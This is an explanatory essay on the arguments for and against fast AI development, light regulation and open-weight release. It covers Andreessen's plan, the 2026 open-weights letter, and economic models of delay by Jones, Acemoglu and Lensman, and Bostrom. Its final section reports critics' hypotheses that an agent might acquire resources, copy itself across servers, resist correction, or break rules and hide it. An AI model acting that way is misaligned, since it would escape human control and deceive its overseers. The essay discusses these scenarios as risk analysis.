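# Arguments for and against faster AI development, light regulation and open-source release

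## What is the case for fast AI with few rules, and who makes it?

Accelerationists think companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible and under few new rules. Most also think developers should let anyone download their models, and that governments and companies should work together to use AI to defend against its misuse. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web-browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put these ideas into a five-point plan in 2023. US policy has since moved a long way towards that plan, and in July 2026 a coalition that soon grew to more than 200 companies endorsed much of its position on openness. Critics argue that the accelerationist approach makes a catastrophe more likely, concentrates power, or leaves people unprotected against harms AI already causes.

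### What it means to release a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the model text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights determine what the model does. They can be stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

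The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers or a licensed host's, and customers send requests there and get answers back. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model altogether. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the signed letter of July 2026, defines open-weight models as those that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. The developer loses its control over such a model once the weights are released. The download doesn't include the developer's filters and monitoring, and although the model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, a user can train that refusal away.

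Strictly speaking, open-source AI means that the developer publishes the model's weights, its code, and enough about the training data for others to study the model and rebuild it. Publishing only the weights is more like releasing a finished program without its source code, because people can run and alter it but cannot easily read it. Many people still call any open-weight model "open source", including in much of the political argument.

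Lawmakers, for their part, can aim at how companies build and release models or at what people do with them. A duty to test a model for help with biological weapons before release is a rule on development. A prosecution for fraud with a cloned voice enforces a rule on use. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, speak for a16z on policy and want lawmakers to regulate harmful use and leave model development alone. The computer scientist Andrew Ng offers a comparison that supports them: Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, likens AI to electricity, a technology with so many uses that it is hard to say what it is for. (The comparison is less friendly to light regulation than it looks. Governments regulate power stations and wiring as well as appliances.)

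The choice between the two kinds of rule matters most for open models, because a developer that has already released its weights cannot fulfil a duty to monitor users or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A closed developer can fulfil such a duty with some expense and trouble.

### The five points and what each rests on

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, and three other senators held a series of meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The four, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts across the series. Andreessen's statement for the October forum on innovation repeated the plan from the end of his June essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", published on a16z's website. He told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and was leading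 to demands for new laws, as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. A month before the essay appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress to regulate AI.

In outline, the plan runs as follows.

1. Large AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, but the government should not let them achieve regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve a firm instead of the public.
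2. Startups should have the same freedom. The government should neither protect big companies against them nor give them assistance.
3. Open-source AI should spread without regulatory barriers and compete with companies of both sizes.
4. Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence in each area where people might misuse it, and against older problems such as disease.
5. The United States and its allies should combine private industry, science and government to keep China from dominating AI.

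Andreessen argues for speed on the grounds that AI adds to the supply of intelligence, so it should improve nearly everything that intelligence improves, and delay postpones the gains. He cites research in which more intelligent people do better on many outcomes, including school, income, health and length of life, and he credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. The research is weaker support than he suggests, because it compares people with one another, and some of the outcomes he lists, such as occupational status, are partly a matter of rank, which cannot rise for everybody. He gives no source for the 10,000-fold figure, which is far above the usual estimates of growth in income per person. But the argument does not depend on either claim. Better science and cheaper expertise have made people healthier and richer before, and a technology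 that supplied more of both could plausibly do so again.

Andreessen answers worries about jobs with the standard economic argument that machines raise output per worker and lower prices, so people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work at higher pay. He applies this even to AI that could replace all human labour, which he thinks would push prices towards zero and set off an enormous boom. In a later text he adds David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle implies that people would still have something to sell, but it does not determine what price they would get for it, which is what most of the worry is about.

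The case for speed also depends on whether it adds danger, and Andreessen flatly denies the largest danger, that AI will decide to kill humanity. He calls the idea a "category error" because AI is not alive and has no goals, and he complains that people who warn of it never say what evidence would prove them wrong. It is fair to ask that of any scientific claim. But his point about AI not being alive does not answer most of the people he is criticizing, who worry that a system might use means nobody intended to pursue an objective it picked up in training. It could do that without feelings or instincts.

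Andreessen bases his case against new rules on a story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction while bootleggers quietly favoured the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of his argument, the Baptists are those who spread the moral panic about AI, and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win, and offers as proof the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger, but this does not show that the law caused their growth, and economists have studied the effect of regulation on firm size with much better data than one example. Still, his worry that regulation helps large companies explains an odd feature of his plan, which asks the government in a single sentence to leave big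 companies free to act and to deny them its protection.

He gives two arguments for openness. The first is that freely available models help students learn, give people with little money good tools, and put pressure on companies even where the companies' own models are better. The second is that stopping the spread of AI isn't feasible. AI is "math and code", he writes, the methods are in free courses and papers, and stopping their spread would take a world government watching every computer. This second argument is strong for published methods and for weights already released, which anyone can copy in a few hours. It is much weaker for frontier models (the most capable of their day) that haven't been trained yet, because training one takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which few organisations own.

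Andreessen rejects four of the five risks he discusses before turning to China, but he accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He argues that hacking, theft, terrorism and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so the police should prevent and prosecute them, and that lawmakers can ban any new bad use somebody finds. He also argues that the capabilities that help attackers can help defenders. Against fake videos, for example, he proposes cryptographic signatures that let people prove who they are and that their recordings are real. His plan depends on courts and police that can deter the worst crimes and on defenders who adopt new tools about as quickly as attackers do, but it does not itself provide either.

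Andreessen's essay ends with China, which he ranks above every other danger. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to export that approach along with its networks and loans. He wants the West to win outright, as he says Ronald Reagan did in the Cold War, by pushing AI into the whole economy as hard as it can. This is in tension with his third point, because a Chinese company or army can also download weights that are open to everyone. Defenders of the plan usually reply that the greater danger is a world that builds on Chinese models because America offered none.

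### From a subculture to US policy

Others expressed the attitude behind the plan before Andreessen did. In May 2022 four pseudonymous writers published a newsletter on what they called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism", the movement whose members had done much to spread concern about AI catastrophe. The best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", was later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and his followers base their case for growth on physics. They say that life is one of the ways the universe increases entropy, and that a civilisation advances as it captures and uses more energy. Their political conclusion is that many AI systems competing in a free market would be safer than a few under government supervision. One can accept that conclusion without the physics, and most people who argue for fast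 AI never mention entropy.

Andreessen (2023) moved close to this group in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he posted eight days before the Senate forum. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and lists the accounts of two e/acc founders first among his "patron saints". His list of enemies, which he describes as bad ideas and not bad people, includes existential risk, tech ethics, the precautionary principle, monopolies and regulatory capture. His June essay had treated AI as an opportunity that panic might waste, but in the manifesto he writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that it is a form of murder to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, with the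 rest going to everybody else. That estimate supports technology in general, but it is based on past innovations and cannot show who will capture the value of AI.

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described Andreessen's attack on regulation as bolder than anything Silicon Valley had heard for years. The following summer his firm turned it into a lobbying programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) announced that they would support politicians who back technology startups and oppose those who do not, regardless of party or any other issue. They argued that incumbents "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by asking for rules that new firms cannot meet. The 2023 plan had ruled out government help for startups, but the 2024 agenda went beyond asking to be left alone and called for a government-wide effort to make American technology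 companies succeed abroad.

The Trump administration took up many of these positions in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that February that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should check whom the rules would benefit. a16z asked for a policy framework that put American competitiveness first in its recommendations for the administration's national AI plan. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, directed agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and encouraged open-source and open-weight models, with the stated aim of winning a global race. The plan departed from Andreessen's position by also calling for government scientists to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

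The letter on open weights came a year later, on 24 July 2026. A week earlier, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it claimed rivalled the best American ones, and some policymakers in Washington had talked of cracking down on Chinese AI. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition and that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

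The signatories argue mainly from economics. Open weights let a hospital or small company build on an advanced model without training its own, and reserve expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. They say customers also keep control of their data and can change supplier, and that competition among model developers spreads to chips, cloud services and applications. On safety, they admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. They compare open weights to open-source software, where many readers find and fix flaws. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, and anyone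 who kept a copy of a flawed version can still use it.

Their requests are more modest than Andreessen's plan. They want the government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask lawmakers not to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself, and to address unlawful extraction from closed models through narrower laws. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones. Google also signed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to sign and published its own position.

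### Speed, openness and defence as separate commitments

Signing a letter in support of open weights does not mean endorsing the other four points. Closed developers normally pursue speed without openness, hurrying to build their next model and selling access to it. Favoring speed without openness can also be a deliberate position on China, since a country that wants to stay ahead may not want to publish the technology behind its lead.

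It is also coherent to support open release without supporting faster development. OpenAI signed the July letter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that month. According to Willison, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and its scientists may not share the same views, but the two requests are compatible. A government could leave existing models free to download and still want the means to slow the development of much stronger ones.

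Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto within weeks in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", as Fortune (2023) reported. He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Andreessen treats technological progress as one thing to speed up. Buterin thinks the order matters, because some technologies make attack easier and others make protection easier, and people can choose to push the protective ones ahead. Specialists call the balance between attack and protection the offence-defence balance. Both men want AI-assisted defence, but Andreessen also wants to develop everything else at full speed.

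Buterin is also more willing to restrain developers. In a January 2025 follow-up, summarised by Coinlive, he proposed legal liability for users, deployers and developers of AI, and a mechanism in industrial-scale hardware that would allow a worldwide "soft pause". Few accelerationists would accept either. His case for defensive technology has still attracted investors. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for it after his essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed him.

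### The critics, and who stands to gain

Opponents of the plan disagree with one another almost as much as with Andreessen. Some fear catastrophe, including the loss of human control over AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, spoke for them at the same Senate forum. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) contains his five policy recommendations. Others are concerned about power, and expect fast development under few rules to leave wealth and influence with whoever owns the most computing capacity. Some of them agree with Andreessen on open weights, which they welcome as a counterweight.

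A third group focuses on current harms, such as fraud and discrimination. Nicole Gill, who runs the campaign group Accountable Tech, objected to Andreessen's place at the forum and warned supporters that a profit-driven free-for-all would fail workers and society at large. A critic in Tech Policy Press accused a16z of opposing the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, because its enforcement might hurt the firm's investments. Andreessen's answer to misuse depends on agencies enforcing existing laws, yet he and Horowitz list aggressive investigations and prosecutions by agencies among the threats to startups. This is a real difficulty for their position, though the charge that the firm wants fraud to go unpunished goes too far.

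Nearly everyone in the argument has money at stake. a16z's funds hold investments in numerous AI developers, and its *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source ones. Shepard points out that Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread the use of AI. Cloud companies can rent out the machines that run those models. Developers of closed models have enormous costs to recoup, and limits on open weights or on distillation would spare them cheaper competition. Safety researchers and campaigners mostly live on salaries, grants and donations from people who share their concern, which Andreessen uses against them. He also writes that exposing motives is not enough and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits, but shortly afterward he compares his opponents to a cult. Commercial interests do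 not predict positions as neatly as either side implies. Google and OpenAI, for example, signed the letter for open models although they both sell access to closed ones.

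## What does slower AI development cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". If AI will cure diseases and raise incomes, a year's delay means those benefits arrive a year later, and some people die before they can enjoy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI catastrophe, has since made this argument forcefully. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, or about 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

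The 62 million figure is an upper limit, because the only deaths that count against a delay are those AI would have prevented. The true number depends on how much AI can do for medicine and how soon patients would get the results.

### Measured gains and forecasts

In studies published in 2025, researchers found useful gains from AI on some tasks but little sign of them in pay or hours. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained most. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards they still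 thought it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better than the early-2025 ones they used, so the trial is a poor guide to current models, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

Gains on single tasks also don't always add up to gains for an economy. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no significant change in their pay or hours.

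AI has helped to produce a promising drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine developed the drug, rentosertib, using AI to help pick both the biological target and the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in patients on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger one has to confirm the result before anyone can claim that the drug saves lives.

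Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth up to 2040. In another paper, Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Some economists take seriously the possibility that AI will automate research and push growth to 10% a year or more, about five times the rate Americans are used to. Nobody has measured an effect that large, but the strong version of the argument from delay depends on it, because gains like those from a customer-support assistant would not justify risking lives.

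### Growth against the risk of extinction

Suppose AI could raise growth as much as optimists expect, but could also kill everyone, as pessimists fear. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, calculates how long it would make sense to keep using AI in that case. His first model uses only a few quantities.

Each year of using the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability d of ending humanity. Jones compares the two by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A typical American estimate of that value is $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. Another year of using the AI gains g and loses, on average, d times the value of a year of life. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as that value is below g/d.

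Jones takes g as 10% and d as 1%, so g/d is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption, which is less than 10, so society should start. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra purchase matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When it is worth 10, society should stop.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, so it rises very slowly. For it to reach 10, consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving a 1% annual risk of extinction for 40 years is about 67%, so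 the optimal choice in the model is to accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

With a curvature of 2, the value of life is 1 less than 7 times consumption. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%. With a curvature of 3, reaching 10 takes 2.4 years and carries a total risk of 2%.

The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when curvature is above 1. In Jones's numbers for a curvature of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could bring. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, while extinction would take away the six-sevenths they already have. With log utility there is no ceiling, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any risk. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a curvature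 above 1.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either adopts the AI and faces all the danger at once, or never adopts it and carries on with 2% growth. The model can also include longer lives. Jones supposes that AI might halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

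| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, longer life matters far more than wealth. Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units", so preventing one directly offsets the other, whereas the value of extra consumption has a ceiling. He discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year and adds a 1% death rate, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, and someone offered a third more could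 accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything. Defenders of speed should therefore talk about medicine first and GDP second, as Bostrom does.

### How much of Jones's result is a guess

There is some evidence for the starting value of 6, because economists can observe how much more pay people require to accept slightly more dangerous work. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", but the result depends heavily on them. If d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5, which is below 6, and stopping at once is optimal in the model under every curvature he tries.

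He also chose 10% growth as a deliberately generous assumption about AI. If AI added only the 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points that Acemoglu and Lensman use in their examples, then under the same formula, any extinction risk above 0.1% to 0.3% a year would not be worth taking.

Andreessen would put d close to zero, and the formula then supports his position even under cautious assumptions. With d at 0.01%, a curvature of 2 and growth still at 10%, the best choice in the model is to use AI for about 50 years, at a total risk of about 0.5%. So accelerationists and their critics disagree mostly about how large the risk of catastrophe is, which the next section examines, and less about how much wealth is worth. But Jones also warns that g and d are linked. An AI capable of transforming the economy within a few years is the kind most likely to be dangerous, so a very high g is hard to defend together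 with a very low d.

His model counts everyone alive at each date, including people born later, and gives distant years less weight. It also gives everyone the average income, though he points out that real people would disagree about which gambles to accept. People in the poorest countries might reasonably accept gambles that rich people would refuse, because extra consumption is worth so much to them. This is an uncomfortable point for critics in rich countries who want to slow AI development, but it holds only if the gains reach the poor, which he assumes they do.

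The model's largest omission, which Jones acknowledges, is that safety work might reduce the risk while society waits. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added this possibility. An error in the original code kept it from finding the best answer. After correcting the error in August 2025, Houlden reported that pauses were optimal in some cases.

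### Why it can pay to adopt a better technology more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman worry instead about harms short of extinction, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-assisted cyber attacks, and about what happens when people cannot stop using AI once they have adopted it. They give the example of secondary schools, where teachers might find it impossible to remove AI even after it became clear that students were learning less.

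In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back and will keep suffering damage. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely. In their numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

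The best policy is to let sectors adopt the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least harm. Adoption is usually slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly confident that no disaster is coming. If the old technology improves at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves at 2.6% and almost 60 years when it improves at 3.8%.

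Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement means larger losses in sectors that can't switch back. And when output is growing quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so waiting a few years loses only a small part of it. This result depends on a strong assumption, that the damage in a sector would exceed everything the new technology produces there. Where damages are smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement calls for faster adoption, though still not all at once. Their example sets damages at one to five times a sector's output and assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. For the initial 20% risk of disaster, they doubled the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to allow for lesser disasters.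 The 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not a timetable.

The model measures welfare for one representative household, which values output minus damage and is indifferent to risk. It doesn't include individual illness or death, so it leaves out the patient who can't wait 40 years. An accelerationist can fairly object that this omits the strongest part of the case for speed. But the household's indifference to risk strengthens the result. Caution is optimal in the model even without risk aversion, because waiting brings information and switching can't always be undone.

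Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too fast, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. They might also start using it in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media, where pervasive AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

### The same philosopher on both sides

Bostrom has made both the best-known argument for patience and the most forceful one for speed, in two papers that differ mainly in whose welfare he counts.

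Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts everyone who might ever live. An advanced civilisation could spread to other stars, so each moment of delay wastes resources that could have supported people. Supposing about 10 trillion stars in the local group of galaxies he considers, with 10 billion people around each, he estimates that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concludes that safety should take priority over speed whenever the two conflict, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, cutting the risk of losing them by one percentage point is worth 10 million years, so he concludes that it would justify a delay of that length.

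He had already noted in 2003 that the conclusion changes if we care mainly about people who already exist. They will die of old age during a long delay, and they gain little if other people colonise the galaxy later. His 2026 paper analyses this view quantitatively.

It assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of success times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of annihilation below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

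Bostrom next asks how long to delay launch while researchers make the system safer. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for each starting risk and rate of safety progress. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, the delays are 2.6 and 3.9 years. For a starting risk of 1%, it is nearly always best to launch at once.

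A large risk remains at the end of these seemingly moderate delays. In the cases with 10% annual progress, under the formula, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone dies is still about 19%. Below that point, another year of safety work would remove less than two percentage points of risk, while each person has a 2.5% chance of dying from something else that year. The calculation is correct given its assumptions, but the result depends heavily on leaving out everyone not yet born. Adding even a modest value for humanity's future would make launching at a 19% risk look reckless.

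The results also depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and so on the assumptions that superintelligence can stop ageing and that people would value the thousandth extra year about as much as the first. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3%, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If the launch carries a 50% risk that no amount of work can reduce, the same discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. Doubling the assumed quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one. Old, sick and poor people generally gain more from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, and giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay further.

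The model also makes no distinction between a given chance that everyone dies and the certain death of the same share of the population, though most people would regard these as very different. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, under the simplest version of the model, a launch certain to kill 96 in every 100 people would be justified if the other four lived long enough. (Jones's model also equates the death of a tenth of the population with a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and he accepts that many people see the second as worse.) Maximising average lifespan can therefore justify terrible choices, which is a good reason to treat the model's results as one consideration among several.

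Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper complained that people would quote its surgery metaphor and forget how many moral and practical problems the calculation sets aside. The reply was that counting only existing people may be only one part of a sound view. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

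Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution, however. Jones lowered the discount rate in a scenario where AI brings infinite consumption. With a curvature of 2 and no change in death rates, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, as *Astronomical Waste* would lead one to expect. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper, because the two compare different choices. In Jones's model a society that refuses AI never gets the longer lives, whereas in Bostrom's paper it gets them later. A temporary delay loses much less than a permanent refusal, and most proposals to slow AI down are for a delay.

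### What a delay has to achieve

A delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it. Based on his model, Bostrom recommends launching at once, even at a 95% risk, if safety work achieves nothing and future years count in full, because waiting would only let people die before the launch. If safety work progresses very fast, only a short wait is needed, since the work is soon finished. He recommends long delays when the danger is high and researchers reduce it slowly but steadily.

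Nobody knows how fast AI safety work progresses, and the rate probably isn't constant. Bostrom expects it to be highest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. A few months then might be worth more than years of earlier work. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, even speeding up the early stage is worthwhile, because the productive pause comes sooner.

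This plan is coherent, but it requires developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom says that a company with a clear lead could use some of that time to work on safety, but that current leads are a few months at most. His plan also assumes that the dangerous stage comes after the decision to deploy. If a system could cause a catastrophe while its developer was still training or testing it, a pause before deployment would come too late.

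Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people ignore the next warning, or push research into secret military programmes and less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could cause a sudden jump in capability that was more dangerous than steady progress. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely each of these is, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for arguing against every pause.

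Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information about the danger arrives with time, even if few sectors have adopted the technology, which favours waiting. But if people learn mainly by using AI, waiting teaches them little. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can discover harms early enough to limit them. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that early use in a few sectors might be worthwhile for this reason. They also accept that faster adoption could be the best policy if rules or other measures could prevent misuse.

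In their model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the model supports slow adoption but gives no reason to slow development. In reality, slower adoption would probably slow development too, because developers use revenue from today's customers to pay for future AI models.

Building AI faster doesn't make people adopt it at the same pace, which also weakens the case for acceleration. Bostrom has good reason to stress the medical benefits in this paper, yet he thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Better AI could propose drugs that fail less often, but researchers would still need years to find out whether patients on a drug live longer. Where trials, regulators and hospitals set the pace,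 a frontier model that arrives a year earlier may bring a cure forward by much less than a year. Hospitals and drug companies could save some of the same lives by making better use of the models they already have, without the added risk of developing more advanced ones.

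## Does faster development raise the risk of disaster?

Jones had to assume a value for the yearly risk of extinction in his model because nobody can measure it directly. But critics of fast development explain how they think a disaster would happen, and the events of 2026 give some evidence about the steps they describe.

### The critics' argument

Nobody can yet predict from a model's weights how it will act in an unfamiliar situation, so developers rely mainly on tests, which can miss a fault that appears only in circumstances no tester thought of. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Critics of faster development say that capabilities improve faster than alignment and testing, because more money and computing power reliably produce a more capable model but not a better-aligned one.

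Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made this case with 23 co-authors in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and they asked large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They worried most about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent with a harmful goal might win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to servers around the world, and by then people might be unable to stop it.

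Competition gives each AI company a reason to test less than the companies would choose if they decided together. A company that spends six more months on testing bears the whole cost in lost sales, but everyone shares the benefit, including its rivals.

AI could also take over much of the work of improving AI. People would then have less time to understand a model that causes minor trouble before they have to deal with one that could cause serious trouble. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might make humans more likely to lose control.

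In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international ban. They say that training rewards behaviour, and that the goals it produces may match the intended ones only under training conditions. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that people now also satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI much more capable than people could prevent them from correcting it, so methods developed on weaker systems would have to work on the first attempt.

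If they are right, developing AI somewhat more slowly only postpones extinction. The case for a slower pace depends on a more moderate view, that the danger is real but researchers can reduce it if they have time. Bengio and Hinton's article fits that view. The claims about lagging tests and commercial pressure are also easier to believe than the claim about extinction, which depends on an AI getting far ahead of everyone trying to contain it before they react.

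### Why accelerationists doubt it

Andreessen's objection that a machine has no wants is best read as a challenge to explain where a drive for power would come from. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without one died out, but a model that completes tasks for users has no such history. Critics reply that more access and time would help an agent with almost any difficult task, so it might seek them without caring about survival. Researchers can test this prediction about behaviour, which partly answers Andreessen's complaint that the fear is untestable. They can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can observe whether capable agents break rules to finish a task, whether they do so more often as training goes on, and whether they try to hide it.

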